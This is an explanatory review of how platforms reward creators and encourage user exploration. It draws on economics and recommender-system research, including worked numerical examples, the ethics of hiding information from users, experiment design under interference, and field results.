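Suppose the platform guarantees 10 views, requires 3 engaged viewers, offers 20 more views for passing and shares half the revenue. If quality costs the creator $60\mu^2$, the ideal bounty is 8.3.

| | No bounty | Bounty of 3 | Bounty of 8.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a viewer engages | 4% | 18% | 33% |
| Chance of passing | 0.8% | 26% | 69% |
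| Value of engagement minus effort cost | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| Platform's profit per newcomer | 0.2 | 0.6 | −1.8 |

The ideal bounty creates the most value, but in this example it pays the creator more than the total value created. A platform that has to cover its costs would do better with the smaller bounty, which still quadruples the newcomer's quality.

The bounty works best when the result of the test is in doubt, because extra effort hardly changes the outcome if almost everyone passes or almost no one does. Nguyen therefore suggests setting the bar so that 30–70% of newcomers pass. The alternative is a small bonus for every engaged view during the test. Inducing slightly more effort costs half as much through the bounty as through the bonus when the bounty is 3, but only 12% less when it is 8.3. Paying for each test view whether or not anyone engages gives newcomers no incentive to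 put in more effort.

The guaranteed views should come as early as possible. A creator values this month's views more than next year's, so early views strengthen her incentive. They don't make the test less informative, because the chance of passing depends on how many guaranteed views there are, not on when they arrive.

When so much depends on three engaged viewers, a real newcomer could cheat by asking three friends to engage. The platform should therefore choose the test audience itself and count only their responses.

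Exposure for newcomers can also be an investment. *Dynamic Traffic Allocation for Revenue Maximization on Creator Economy Platform* (2026) models a platform that earns money from followers as well as adverts. Giving views to an emerging creator instead of a star may bring in less advertising revenue today, but it can build a following that earns the platform money later.

### Keeping up quality after the test

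Once a creator has passed, her exposure depends on what the ranking algorithm has learned about her. Hu, Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt show in *Incentivizing High-Quality Content in Online Recommender Systems* that standard learning algorithms can give established creators almost no reason to keep putting in effort.

In each round of the model, the platform sends one user to one of $J$ creators before seeing any of their new content. The recommendation is worth 1 to the chosen creator. Content of quality $p$ costs any creator $p^k$ to make, and creators value a reward received one round later at only $\delta$ times its immediate value. One standard algorithm, LinHedge, favours creators whose past content has suited the user. Its learning rate $\eta_t$ determines how strongly each past item counts. This rate usually falls over time in proportion to $1/\sqrt{t}$, so that random variation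 doesn't keep changing the ranking.

Consider a creator who skips her effort in round $t$. She saves $p^k$. Her chance of a recommendation in each later round falls by at most $\eta_{t+1}(1-\gamma)p$, where $\gamma$ is the share of recommendations that the algorithm makes at random. Making the effort is worthwhile only if the discounted sum of those losses is at least $p^k$, which gives

$$p_t \le \left(\eta_{t+1}(1-\gamma)\,\frac{\delta(1-\delta^{T-t})}{1-\delta}\right)^{1/(k-1)}$$

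when there are $T$ rounds. As the learning rate falls towards zero, so does the highest quality that a creator would choose. With $k = 2$, $\delta = 0.9$, little random recommendation and a learning rate of $1/\sqrt{t}$, the limit is about $9/\sqrt{t}$. It is 0.9 after 100 rounds and 0.09 after 10,000. By then one bad video hardly affects a creator's record.

The remedy is a rule that stays strict however long the record is. Hu and colleagues add a minimum quality $\underline{p}$ to the algorithm and permanently stop recommending anyone who falls below it. If all $J$ creators stay, each can expect $1/J$ of a recommendation per round. A creator who coasts saves $\underline{p}^k$ now but loses her profit in every later round, so she keeps working as long as

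$$\underline{p}^k \le \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\left(\frac{1}{J} - \underline{p}^k\right), \qquad\text{or}\qquad \underline{p} \le \left(\frac{\delta}{J}\right)^{1/k}.$$

With ten creators, the platform can sustain a quality of just under 0.3 until the last round, when creators have no future rounds to lose. If it requires higher quality, creators will make little effort for one round and accept removal.

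The table below gives the bounds for four algorithms. The length $\|\mathbb{E}[u]\|$ of the average taste vector measures how similar users are. It equals 1 if they all want the same thing and falls as their tastes diverge.

| Algorithm | Bound in round $t$ | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| LinHedge | Quality at most of order $(1/\sqrt{t})^{1/(k-1)}$ | Effort fades, even if the platform sees all content afterwards |
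| LinEXP3 | Quality at most of order $(J/\sqrt{t})^{1/k}$ | Effort fades when the platform sees reactions only to what it recommends |
| Removal below one standard | Quality just under $(\delta/J)^{1/k}$ | Effort lasts, but falls as more creators share the audience |
| Removal below individual standards | User welfare at least just under $\delta^{1/k}\,\|\mathbb{E}[u]\|$ | Welfare lasts and doesn't fall as creators are added |

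Individual standards do better because they limit competition for the same users. A creator with the whole audience has ten times as much to lose as one who shares it with nine others, and can sustain a quality of almost 0.95 in the example. The platform can also assign different creators to groups with different tastes. Each creator then has a smaller audience to lose, so this is better than having one creator aim for a compromise only if the groups differ enough. No algorithm in the model can raise user welfare above $(\delta/(1-\delta))^{1/k}$, which is 3 here, so there may be considerable room for improvement.

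Both removal rules require the platform to learn the quality of everything creators make, including items it hasn't recommended. Hu and colleagues leave open whether removal works when the platform sees reactions only to recommended items, as most real platforms do. They also assume that creators plan all their content at the start. The bounds still suggest a reason to use cash for creators who care little about the future, because payment for the quality of this week's video doesn't depend on how much they value next month's audience.

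### Why more accurate matching can reduce output

Exposure also affects how often creators post. Yao, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling User Satisfaction and Creator Productivity Trade-Offs in Recommendation Platforms*, study creators who stick to one subject and choose only how many items to make. If creator $i$ makes $x_i$ items and matches a user's taste with strength $w_i$, she receives a share

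$$\frac{x_i\,e^{b w_i}}{\sum_k x_k\,e^{b w_k}}$$

of that user's attention. A higher $b$ means more accurate matching, and a lower one means more *exploration*, in which the platform also shows weaker matches.

For example, two creators compete for 100 views from the same users. One has a match score of 0.9 with these users and the other has 0.5. Each creator needs 5 views to break even on making a video.

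| How strongly each video by the better match is favoured | Average match | Videos made |
|---|---|---|
| Equally likely to appear | 0.70 | 10 |
| 3 times as likely | 0.80 | 7.5 |
| 9 times as likely | 0.86 | 3.6 |

When recommendations are highly accurate, the better-matched creator gets most of the views even if she posts little, and her rival can't win many by posting more, so neither has much reason to post often. Yao and colleagues prove that with one type of user, satisfaction with the current match always rises with accuracy, but total output falls once accuracy passes some level.

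Some exploration can therefore be worthwhile, but the right amount depends on how much users value a larger supply of content. In the example, moving from the last row to the middle one lowers match quality by 0.06 and adds 3.9 videos, while moving from the middle row to the first lowers it by 0.10 and adds only 2.5. In simulations with 1,000 users and 200 creators, the best level of exploration improved a combined score for satisfaction and output by over 20% compared with almost exact matching. The researchers chose the weight on output, so this is not a measured gain in user welfare. The best policy explored more with users who liked many creators and less with selective users, who lose more from a poor match.

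Cash could achieve the same output without making matches worse. In the last row, a payment worth 2.6 views per video would raise output from 3.6 to 7.5, at a total cost worth 19.5 views. The model holds quality fixed, but in practice paying for every upload would attract filler, so the platform would have to pay only for videos that pass a quality check.

### Learning what to pay

All these formulas require the platform to know how creators respond to rewards. *Online Learning in a Creator Economy* (Zhu, Karimireddy and colleagues, 2023) studies a platform that learns this by trying different contracts. A *return-based* contract gives creators a fixed share of what their content earns for the platform. A *feature-based* contract pays for measured properties of the content, whatever it earns.

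The platform has to learn the contract and the recommendations together, because a contract can look bad simply because the wrong users saw the content it produced. For return-based contracts, the method works as follows:

1. Divide the possible shares into equal steps. For 1,000 rounds, the steps are 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 90%.
2. Offer each share once and see what creators make.
3. For each share, estimate how much each user would value each creator's work, and raise the estimate where there is little data.
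4. Choose the share and recommendations with the highest estimated profit, observe the results and update the estimates.

The optimistic estimates in the third step keep the platform trying options it knows little about. Zhu and colleagues measure the platform's performance by *regret*, the total profit lost compared with using the best contract and recommendations from the start. Over $T$ rounds, regret grows as $T^{2/3}$ for return-based contracts and at most as $T^{(d+1)/(d+2)}$ for feature-based ones, where $d$ reflects the contract's complexity. Ignoring constants, the average loss per round falls to 0.1 after 1,000 rounds with a return-based contract. With a feature-based contract of complexity 4, this could take a million rounds.

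Feature-based contracts can still earn more in the end if the platform pays for the right features. They can also reward quality that doesn't bring in money straight away. A platform with few rounds of data should start with a simple revenue share and add one or two reliable quality measures later.

The method maximises the platform's profit, so it serves users only to the extent that the measured return reflects their welfare. It also assumes that creators respond only to the current contract, which rules out the ratchet effect.

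### Applying the results

The basic test is to compare what another thousand views would be worth to the creator with what the platform could earn from them. A platform can estimate the value to the creator from sponsorship prices, or by offering some creators a choice between views and cash. If the views are worth more to the creator than to the platform, exposure is the cheaper reward.

With newcomers, the platform also has to account for what it learns from showing their work. Even where advertising is lucrative, the platform can't judge a newcomer's work without showing it to someone. When both views and cash are limited, Nguyen recommends increasing each until the last guaranteed view and the last expected dollar add the same value relative to their scarcity.

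| Condition | Favours exposure | Favours cash |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | The creator is good enough to deserve an audience but hasn't reached everyone interested | She is among the ablest, and more views would add little to her income |
| Budget | Cash is short and some users are open to unfamiliar creators | Cash is available and extra views would go mostly to uninterested or selective users |
| Ad value | Adverts earn less per view than the creator gains from it | Adverts earn more per view than the creator gains from it |
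| Stage of career | She is new and needs a test audience, as early as possible | She has just passed the test, or is established and cares little about future exposure |
| Observability | The platform can judge her only by showing her work, or from a long record with a firm minimum standard | The platform can check the quality of each item soon after release, using a measure that is hard to fake |

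## Getting users to explore and to reveal what they want

A platform can't tell whether an unfamiliar video is good until somebody watches it. Later viewers benefit from what the platform learns, but the first viewer gets only the video, so most people would rather stick with what they know. Users also know that the platform learns from what they do. Some skip or like things to change their feed, which makes their behaviour a less reliable guide to what they enjoyed.

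### How a recommendation can persuade someone to explore

*Implementing the “Wisdom of the Crowd”* (Kremer, Mansour and Perry, 2014) studies a platform that aims to maximise users' total welfare but cannot pay users or give them orders. Users arrive one at a time and choose between two items. The platform sees how every choice turned out, but each user sees only its recommendation.

Suppose item A is worth either 1 or 0.2 with equal probability, for an average of 0.6. Item B is worth 2 with probability one quarter and nothing otherwise, for an average of 0.5. The first user picks A, and the platform learns A's value. If it publishes that value, the second user tries B only if A is worth 0.2. If A is worth 1, she and everyone after her will choose A, even though B might be worth twice as much.

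Now suppose the platform gives only a recommendation. It recommends B whenever A is poor, and with probability $p$ when A is good. A user who knows this rule and hears "try B" can work out that A is worth, on average,

$$\frac{0.2 + p}{1 + p}.$$

She follows the advice as long as this is no more than 0.5, so $p$ can be as high as 60%. The second user then tests B with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8, compared with 0.5 under full disclosure. *Exploration and Persuasion* (Slivkins, 2024) proves that no other way of wording or withholding information can do better in a case like this.

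The third user can complete the exploration. The platform recommends B to her if it already knows that B is better, or if nobody has tried B yet. When she is told to try B, there is an even chance that she is the first to try it, in which case she loses 0.5 on average. Otherwise B is known to be better, and she gains 1.5 on average. She therefore follows the advice, and everyone from the fourth user on gets the better item.

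| Average value to | Second user | Third user | Each later user |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information, so everyone picks A | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Full disclosure | 0.75 | 0.825 | 0.825 |
| Recommendations only | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |

Compared with full disclosure, the second and third users lose 0.175 between them. The next two users gain more than that.

Testing B when A is good leaves the tester 0.5 worse off and each later user 0.25 better off on average, so it raises total welfare only if more than two users are still to come. If B could never be worth more than 1, there would be no reason to test it when A is worth 1.

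When A can take any value in a range, Kremer and colleagues show that the platform should have a user test B if A's value falls below a cutoff, and raise the cutoff with each new user, so that B is tested soonest when A is worst. In their example, the chance that the second user explores is one in six under full disclosure and one in three with recommendations. With recommendations, the chance that B has been tested rises to about 70% by the third user and 100% by the fourth. Only a fixed number of users ever have to explore, so the average loss per user shrinks towards zero as more users arrive.

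### From two items to a feed

People's experiences of an item vary, so a platform can't judge it from one person's reaction. The platform has to keep trying uncertain options while also using the best one. This is called a *multi-armed bandit* problem, after a row of slot machines with unknown odds. *Bayesian Incentive-Compatible Bandit Exploration* (Mansour, Slivkins and Syrgkanis, 2015) shows how to turn any algorithm for this problem into one whose advice users will follow. The total loss compared with always choosing the best item increases only by a constant factor.

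The method hides a few tests among many recommendations based on the platform's best guess. Slivkins shows that it is enough to keep the chance of a test below one third of B's expected advantage, counting only the cases where B looks better. In the example, B looks better by 0.3 half the time, so its expected advantage is 0.15 and the platform could test on 5% of occasions. This is far below 60% because the rule has to be safe for any exploration algorithm.

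The constant factor, which researchers call the price of incentives, was exponentially large in the early algorithms, according to *Incentivizing Exploration with Linear Contexts and Combinatorial Actions*. The paper also reports a way to avoid this when beliefs about different items are independent. *Thompson sampling*, a standard method that picks each item with the probability that it is the best one, needs no changes once the platform has a modest number of samples of every item. The platform still has to get those first samples by some other method.

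Hu, Ngo and colleagues (2022), in *Incentivizing Combinatorial Bandit Exploration*, pointed out that all earlier published work dealt with small sets of unrelated options, and extended the approach to choices that combine several items. Immorlica, Mao and colleagues (2019), in *Bayesian Exploration with Heterogeneous Agents*, extended it to users with different tastes. Such differences can make the problem easier, because someone who loves B's genre may try B for her own sake. Slivkins notes that full disclosure can work well with diverse users, though only under strong assumptions.

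People using a feed usually decide whether what it offers is worth their time, rather than choosing between two named items. *Incentive-Aware Recommender Systems in Two-Sided Markets* (Dai, Qi and Jordan, 2022) uses a model closer to this decision. Suppose a viewer values proven videos at 0.8, untested ones at 0.3 on average, and her time at 0.6. She will then keep following the platform's recommendations as long as no more than 40% of them are untested. Dai and colleagues suggest that platforms such as Instagram could use this approach to give new creators an audience. It works only while viewers can't tell which videos are untested, so a label such as "new creator" would weaken it.

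### What users must believe and what they must not see

These results require users to know and trust the platform's rule. If the platform raised $p$ from 60% to 70%, A would be worth 0.53 on average whenever a user was told "try B", and she would ignore the advice. A platform that cares about later users always has an incentive to test a little more than it promised. A platform that revises its ranking every few weeks, as X does, gives users little reason to believe any particular rate.

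Users must also share the platform's initial beliefs and reason correctly from them. Those beliefs must leave some chance that A is worth less than B's average value. If A were worth either 1 or 0.6, both above B's average, no recommendation could make B attractive.

The basic model assumes that users know their position in the queue, but the platform's task is easier if they don't. Kremer and colleagues show that if every position seems equally likely to a user, the platform can do as well as if it made the choices itself. Drivers using a navigation app, for instance, may know only whether they are ahead of the rush hour or in it. But users then have a reason to find out their position.

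The platform has to observe how much each choice benefited the user. A video platform that judges its tests by watch time alone will learn only which item is more engaging, so it should direct some of its survey questions to people who have just watched an untested video.

A larger difficulty is that users learn from one another. Bahar, Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz (2018), in *Recommendation Systems and Self Motivated Users*, point out that the earlier schemes fail even if each user sees only what the previous user chose. Applying the scheme to every second user doesn't help, because each choice reveals something about the one before it. They designed a scheme that works even when each user also sees how the previous choice turned out. It uses payments whose total can be as small as the platform likes, but a smaller budget requires more users. The scheme is complicated even for two items,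 one of which has a known value.

In the A and B example, suppose half of all users privately find out what A is worth. They refuse B when A is good, while the others still follow the platform's advice, so the chance that the second user tests B falls from 0.8 to 0.65. *On Incentivized Exploration beyond Bayesianism and Full-Information* (Chakarov, Cohen and Srebro, 2026) studies a similar case, where each user has an even chance of privately seeing the whole history. If the platform may give only advice that every user would follow, it can never suggest B once A has turned out well. It can still learn which item is better if it may send other kinds of message and accepts that some users will not do what it wants. But Chakarov and colleagues also construct cases where no messages would let it learn this. A platform that displays view counts, likes and comments should therefore expect less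 from persuasion than the basic model predicts.

### Paying users to explore

Money can replace secrecy. A user who can see that A is worth 1 gives up 0.5 on average by trying B, so she needs a payment of 0.5. Peter Frazier and colleagues made this the basis of *Incentivizing exploration* (2014), in which users know everything the platform knows and always take the best immediate offer. Let $b$ be the platform's total payments and $\rho$ the total value users receive, each as a share of the value the platform could achieve by choosing for everyone. If a benefit one round later counts $\gamma$ times as much as one now, the platform can guarantee any combination with

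$$\sqrt{b} + \sqrt{1-\rho} > \sqrt{\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.81$, the guarantees are as follows.

| Payments ($b$) | Guaranteed value ($\rho$), just under |
|---|---|
| 0 | 19% |
| 4% | 51% |
| 16% | 75% |
| 36% | 91% |

These figures cover the worst possible set of items, so most platforms would do better. The first few per cent of spending achieve the most. Under the policy behind the formula, the platform lets the user choose freely with some fixed probability in each round, and otherwise pays her to make the choice that is best in the long run. Steele (2015) reports in *Incentives encourage greater exploration, research finds* that this random switching gives the best return for especially hard problems.

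Secrecy also reduces the payment needed to get users to explore. If the second user doesn't know A's value, a payment of 0.1 is enough to make her try B every time, because she expects 0.5 from B and 0.6 from A. Paying a fully informed user to try B costs 0.5 whenever A is good, or 0.25 on average. Kremer and colleagues conclude that a platform with a limited budget should spend all of it on the second user and rely on recommendations for everyone else.

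*Incentivizing Exploration with Heterogeneous Value of Money* (Han, Kempe and Qiang, 2015) gives the example of a shop that discounts cameras with few reviews. A discount will tempt a professional photographer less than an amateur, so the shop gets more from its budget if past purchases help it guess which customers are professionals. The paper also shows that payment cannot induce the best choices if the payer sees only the result and not the option chosen. A video platform can see which video it has paid someone to watch, but not whether that person was there while it played. Paying for a considered answer about the video would probably work better than paying for the view.

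### Whether hiding information respects users

The second user in the example has a reasonable complaint, because the platform knew what A was worth and telling her would have raised her expected value from 0.60 to 0.75. When A was good, the platform sent her 60% of the time to something it expected to be worth half as much to her. Kremer and colleagues describe a real case in which the president of Waze, the navigation company, admitted that it sometimes recommends a route because Waze has no information about it. They write that Waze must be careful how often it "sacrifices" drivers in this way.

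In the platform's defence, no user expects to do worse than she would without it, since the second user would have got 0.60 from A anyway. Following the recommendation is also the better choice for her given what she knows. With 100 users, the average value is 0.94 under recommendations and 0.82 under full disclosure, so a user who didn't know her place in the queue would prefer recommendations, even though they hide information.

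That argument relies on hypothetical consent, which is weaker than actual consent. Slivkins lists two reactions that the standard model leaves out: people may dislike being singled out for a test, and they may not want to follow advice that comes without evidence. The same theory covers choosing a film and choosing a doctor, and steering someone to a poor operation is much harder to excuse than steering them to a bad film. The models also assume that the platform wants to maximise users' welfare. A platform that hides information to promote its advertisers' products could use the same technique, but the same justification would not apply.

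The strongest defence is that users accepted the bargain, but a platform can claim this only if it publishes its rule, because the model requires users to know how often they will be testing something. The platform can publish the overall rate and still hide which recommendations are tests. It can also limit how often the same person serves as the tester. Dai and colleagues build such a limit into their scheme by accounting for returning users' past experiences, and argue that fixed schedules of tests can't guarantee this protection. For decisions about health or money, openly recruiting and paying volunteers is easier to justify.

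### Users who steer their own feeds

The second problem starts once users understand that the platform tracks their behaviour. Someone who wants less celebrity gossip may skip a gossip story she would have enjoyed. Haupt and colleagues call users *strategic* if they consider how their behaviour will affect later recommendations, and *myopic* if they don't. According to *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025), Haupt and colleagues' model predicts that strategic users will exaggerate whatever distinguishes them from people with other tastes. A listener who likes both jazz and pop might skip pop songs so that the system doesn't take her for a typical pop fan. Haupt and colleagues and Cen and colleagues both report empirical evidence of this behaviour.

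A strategic user skips an item to see less like it, but may have liked the item itself. A platform that treats the skip as dislike will underrate the item for other people. The meaning of a signal can also change when the platform changes or publishes its weights, because people adapt their behaviour to the rule they think the platform uses.

Shirali asks how far ahead a user has to look for steering the recommender to be worthwhile. In the model, the user's reflective System 2 decides whether to accept a recommendation, and her impulsive System 1 determines how long she stays. The recommender is designed to maximise engagement.

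Suppose a user wants music to work to. Calm music is worth 3 to her per recommendation, and songs by a favourite singer are worth 2 because they distract her, but they hold her twice as long. Other users' behaviour has led the system to offer the singer by default. If our user refuses once, the system recognises what kind of listener she is and switches to calm music. Refusing costs her 2 now and gains her 1 on each later recommendation, so she has to care about at least two more recommendations after this one. In general, if the rewarding item is worth $r_b$ and the tempting one $r_a$, her horizon, counting the present recommendation, must exceed

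$$\frac{r_b}{r_b - r_a}.$$

The closer the two values are, the further ahead the user has to look. If the singer's songs were worth 2.7, the user would have to look ten recommendations ahead. Users who don't look far enough ahead accept whatever the system offers, and the system infers that they like it.

A button that takes a little effort to press shortens the horizon. Suppose pressing it costs the user 0.1.

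| Value of the tempting songs | Horizon without the button | Horizon with the button |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 2.1 |
| 2.7 | 10 | 5.8 |

With the button, she can identify herself and still accept the tempting songs almost half the time, so she gives up less. But the button works only if she refuses some of them. If she pressed it and kept accepting every song by the singer, those songs would still produce the most engagement, and the system would keep offering them. Shirali also assumes that users know what each item is worth to them and that the system knows the strategy of every type of user. In practice, people can only guess how the system will respond, so steering is probably harder than these figures suggest.

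### Users who act together

Some users also try to change what others see. In a survey of 100 users for *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026), 32 had deliberately interacted with or avoided content to influence other people's feeds. Readers on TikTok, for example, have organised to boost marginalised authors whose work they believe the algorithm suppresses.

Fedorova and colleagues model a system that predicts each user's tastes from those of similar users. Because it observes only some of people's preferences, it picks up the strongest patterns and misses the tastes of a small group, whose members then get popular items they don't want. If enough mainstream users deliberately engage with a niche item, the system can detect the pattern and give the small group better recommendations. The mainstream users have to engage enough for the system to detect the pattern,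 but not so much that it treats them as niche users and makes their own recommendations worse. Under the paper's conditions, nobody's recommendations get worse and some people's improve.

To test this, the researchers trained a language model on data from the reading site Goodreads to recommend young-adult books. They then retrained it on data altered so that 80% of the readers who mainly liked the 30 most popular books had also added niche titles to their shelves. Recommendations for the niche readers improved significantly, and overall accuracy hardly changed. However, the researchers only simulated the coordination, and few real campaigns could recruit 80% of a mainstream audience.

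In the model, the campaign also benefits the platform, because it improves recommendations and increases engagement, which can mean more advertising. A platform that judges itself by engagement would therefore count the protest as a success and see no reason to fix the fault that caused it. Bots and organised groups leaving negative reviews use the same mechanism, so a platform can't assume that coordinated behaviour helps anyone.

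### Better ways for users to say what they want

Steering a recommender through viewing choices is a burden because the user has to give up something she would have watched to signal what she wants. Explicit controls separate signalling from watching. A listener who presses "less of this while I work" doesn't have to sit through or skip anything, and the platform doesn't have to guess her reason. The control should be quick to use, since in Shirali's model more effort means users must look further ahead for steering to be worthwhile, which excludes the least patient. But a control that takes no effort at all is also easy for a campaign to misuse.

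If pressing "not interested" changes only the user's own feed, a group gains nothing by using it against a creator, but the platform loses some information about what similar users would dislike. A reasonable compromise is to apply each request in full to the user who made it, and to let it affect other users' feeds only when there is no sign of coordination.

Controls do little if the platform keeps maximising engagement regardless. People also stop using a button that seems to have no effect. The platform should therefore check whether content a user has rejected becomes rarer in her feed over the following weeks, and show her what has changed.

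A user whose survey answers affect her own feed has a reason to exaggerate, for example by giving a distracting singer one star out of five. If her answers affect only other people's feeds, she has no reason to lie but also little reason to think carefully. Choosing respondents at random and keeping their answers out of their own recommendations removes most of the motive to exaggerate, and a small payment can make up for the time a careful answer takes. The payment should not depend on the answer, since a bonus for favourable answers would encourage people to give them regardless of what they think. Even a flat fee doesn't guarantee honesty, and it attracts people who want the money, so the platform should compare paid answers with those from unpaid respondents who saw the same items.

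## Testing a reward scheme and detecting gaming after launch

Companies usually evaluate a change with an *A/B test*, giving a random group the new version and comparing it with a group that keeps the old one. The method assumes that what one group receives doesn't affect the other. Rewards for creators break this assumption because creators in both groups compete for the same users.

### Why ordinary A/B tests give wrong answers

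Suppose a platform tests a rule that moves creators' videos up the ranking. It applies the rule to a random half of creators, who end up with 56% of all views. The rule appears to raise views by 27%, because the other half got only 44%, but the treated creators took their extra views from the others. If the platform boosted everyone equally, the order of videos would stay the same and nobody would gain.

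The 56% comes from a real test of a ranking rule for promoted videos on Weixin Channels, a Chinese short-video platform. *Estimating Treatment Effects under Algorithmic Interference* (Zhan, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes the test and calls this distortion *content exposure bias*. A platform can avoid it by comparing likes per view instead of total likes, but then it faces *viewer selection bias*, because the new rule may send videos to a different audience. Suppose keen viewers like 20% of the videos they see and other viewers like 10%. If keen viewers supply 60% of the views for treated videos and 40% for the rest, the like rates will be 16% and 14%, even when the videos are equally good.

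These biases can reverse a decision. On one outcome in the Weixin test, the usual comparison showed a significant improvement, while a test that kept the two groups apart showed significant harm.

If a test assigns users rather than creators to the new rule, both groups of users still watch the same creators, as *Creator-Side Recommender System* (2025) points out. Any change in what creators make therefore reaches both groups and does not show up in the comparison. Few creators will change what they make for a small test group anyway. Some features cannot be tested this way at all. *Correcting for Interference in Experiments* (2023) describes features on Douyin, TikTok's Chinese counterpart, that the company introduces for particular creators and so cannot hide from particular viewers. Creators with the feature compete with the rest for viewers' free time, attention and phone battery.

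Creators also need time to notice a new reward and change what they make, as the three-week test of reweighted exposure suggested. A short test therefore mostly measures how existing videos perform under the new rule. It can miss gaming as well, because tricks take time to discover and spread.

A creator can't respond to a rule she doesn't know about. Secretly boosting her videos shows how she reacts to more attention, but not what she would do if the platform promised more attention for longer videos. To learn that, the platform has to announce the rule to the test group and accept that some creators in the group will tell others.

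### What each design can identify

| Design | Who gets the new rule | What the comparison identifies | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| User-side | Random users | How users respond to existing content | Both groups share the same creators |
| Creator-side | Random creators | What a creator gains while others lack the rule | The groups compete for views |
| Cluster | Whole communities of users and creators, such as speakers of one language | The effect of a full launch within a community | Few communities are self-contained |
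| Two-sided | Random creators, and random users who see only those creators | The effect of a full launch in a smaller market | Users have less to choose from |
| Switchback | Everyone, in alternating periods | The immediate effect | Creators' responses carry over into the next period |

Zhan and colleagues could not use clusters, because the content on Weixin was too interconnected, or switchbacks, because too much else changed over time. They used a two-sided design with three separate markets of equal size. The first ran entirely on the new rule and the second on the old one. The third ran an ordinary creator-side test, so the researchers could check whether that simpler design gave the right answer.

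Their method models the competition for views. When several items compete for one place in the feed, item $k$ wins it with probability

$$p_k = \frac{e^{s_k + W_k u_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j + W_j u_j}}$$

where $s_k$ is its score under the old rule, $u_k$ is what the new rule adds, and $W_k$ is 1 if its creator is in the treatment group and 0 otherwise. Neural networks estimate $s$ and $u$ for each viewer and item from the creator-side test, and a further model predicts how viewers respond to what they see. The researchers then set every $W$ to 1, set every $W$ to 0, and compare the predicted outcomes. If two equally good videos compete and only one is treated, an added score of 0.24 gives it 56% of the views. If both are treated, each gets 50%.

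The corrected estimates were close to the results from the separate markets on all three outcomes the researchers examined. The method suits the last stage of ranking, when only a few candidates remain. It treats the existing content as fixed, so it corrects for competition but not for slow changes in supply. *Producer-Side Experiments Based on Counterfactual Interleaving Designs for Online Recommender Systems* (2023) addresses the related problem of how to merge two rankings into one feed when each group of creators has its own ranking rule.

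The two-sided and cluster designs are the most informative for a payment scheme because they let the whole market adjust. If creators share a fixed pot of money, the platform also has to give each group its own pot, or one group's success will lower the other's pay.

### What it costs to split the market

Separating the groups changes the market the platform is trying to study. *The Price of Isolation* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect at Snap, the company behind Snapchat. Every group had the same ranking policy, so any difference came from the separation. One group of viewers could see new and little-known posts from 70% of creators, a second group from 10% and a third from 2%.

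| Change compared with the 70% group | 10% of creators | 2% of creators |
|---|---|---|
| Story views | −1.2% | −7.6% |
| Viewing time | −12.3% | −29.8% |
| Stories watched to the end | −19.0% | −41.8% |

Viewers in the second group opened almost as many stories but finished far fewer. A platform that tracked only views would have missed most of the damage. Across the whole feed, which also included established content, the effects were about a tenth as large.

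The likely reason is that the best match in a small selection is usually worse than the best match in a large one. If the quality of matches follows a power law, keeping a share $p$ of creators reduces engagement by

$$1 - p^{1/\alpha}$$

where a larger $\alpha$ means that exceptionally good matches are rarer. For finished stories, Shen and colleagues estimate an $\alpha$ of 9.2. Moving from 70% of creators to 10% keeps one seventh of them, which gives the 19% loss in the table.

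This formula doesn't depend on the platform's size, so more content would not help. To keep the loss in finished stories below 5%, each group would need 62% of creators, which is impossible with two groups. A limit of 10% would require 38% in each, leaving room for only one experiment at a time.

Snap's data can't show that the power law is right, and under some other distributions the loss shrinks as the platform grows. Shen and colleagues calculate that the practical difference is small. Under one plausible alternative, a hundred times as much content would reduce a 19% loss only to 17%. In a separate test, they removed a random 10% of all content for each viewer. Viewing time fell by 1.2%, and the formula's prediction of 0.7% was within the margin of error. But the formula underestimated the losses in the 2% group, where good matches may have run out.

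Most of this loss cancels when a platform compares two equally small markets. But creators also respond to the smaller market, submitting 2.4% fewer posts when it had 10% of creators and viewers and 3.6% fewer when it had 2%. Rewards often have effects of about this size, so a platform should first run the design without changing anything, as Snap did.

### What field experiments on rewards have found

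In *Personalized Policy Learning through Discrete Experimentation*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) worked with a large short-video platform to test payments to creators who had posted on fewer than three days in the previous four weeks. From 23 to 29 August 2021, the platform offered four random groups 178, 358, 538 or 718 points for posting at least one video. A hundred points were worth about one US cent. A control group got no offer. The analysis covers about 7.4 million creators.

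| Reward | Increase in the share of creators who posted | Cost per additional creator who posted |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 cents | 13.0% | 15 cents |
| 3.6 cents | 16.2% | 26 cents |
| 5.4 cents | 18.3% | 35 cents |
| 7.2 cents | 19.7% | 44 cents |

The last column assumes that everyone who posted claimed the reward. Its figures are much higher than the reward because the platform also pays people who would have posted anyway. For every 100 creators who would have posted without a reward, the lowest payment attracts 13 more, so the platform pays 113 people to gain 13. Raising the payment from the third level to the fourth costs about $1.60 for each additional creator.

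Zhang and colleagues recorded only whether someone posted. A meaningless two-second clip would have earned the same reward as a careful tutorial, so the experiment doesn't show whether the money produced anything worth watching. The least productive creators responded less to the rewards than the others did. The researchers' main contribution is a method for estimating the effects of untested reward levels. When they left out one of the four levels and predicted its effect from the rest, the average error was about 2%.

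Exposure had a smaller effect on output than the payments had on participation. *Viewer Traffic Allocation for Small Creator Development* (Hu, Huang and Zhang, 2024) describes how an Asian short-video platform raised the ranking of 480,048 creators with fewer than 1,000 followers for two weeks in March 2022. These creators received 3.7 times as much exposure as 480,353 similar creators, posted 5.87% more videos and gained almost four times as many new followers. Likes and comments per view did not change significantly, and shares per view may have risen slightly.

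Hu, Huang and Zhang conclude that quality didn't suffer, but these rates measure engagement, which gaming can also raise. The boosted creators also commented on their own videos 18% more often. They count this as effort, and it may well be, but a creator could also comment to make a video look popular.

Another experiment on the same platform suggests what viewers could lose from such a boost. For ten days in December 2022, the platform removed half of small creators' videos from the pool available to 4.5 million viewers. Those viewers' watch time rose by 0.33% compared with that of 9.1 million others. The most active viewers, who account for 42% of all watch time, watched slightly less and from fewer categories. Small creators' videos therefore seem to matter more to people who watch a lot. Neither experiment measured viewers' opinions, and the platform ran them months apart, so they can't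 be combined into a single estimate of the boost's value.

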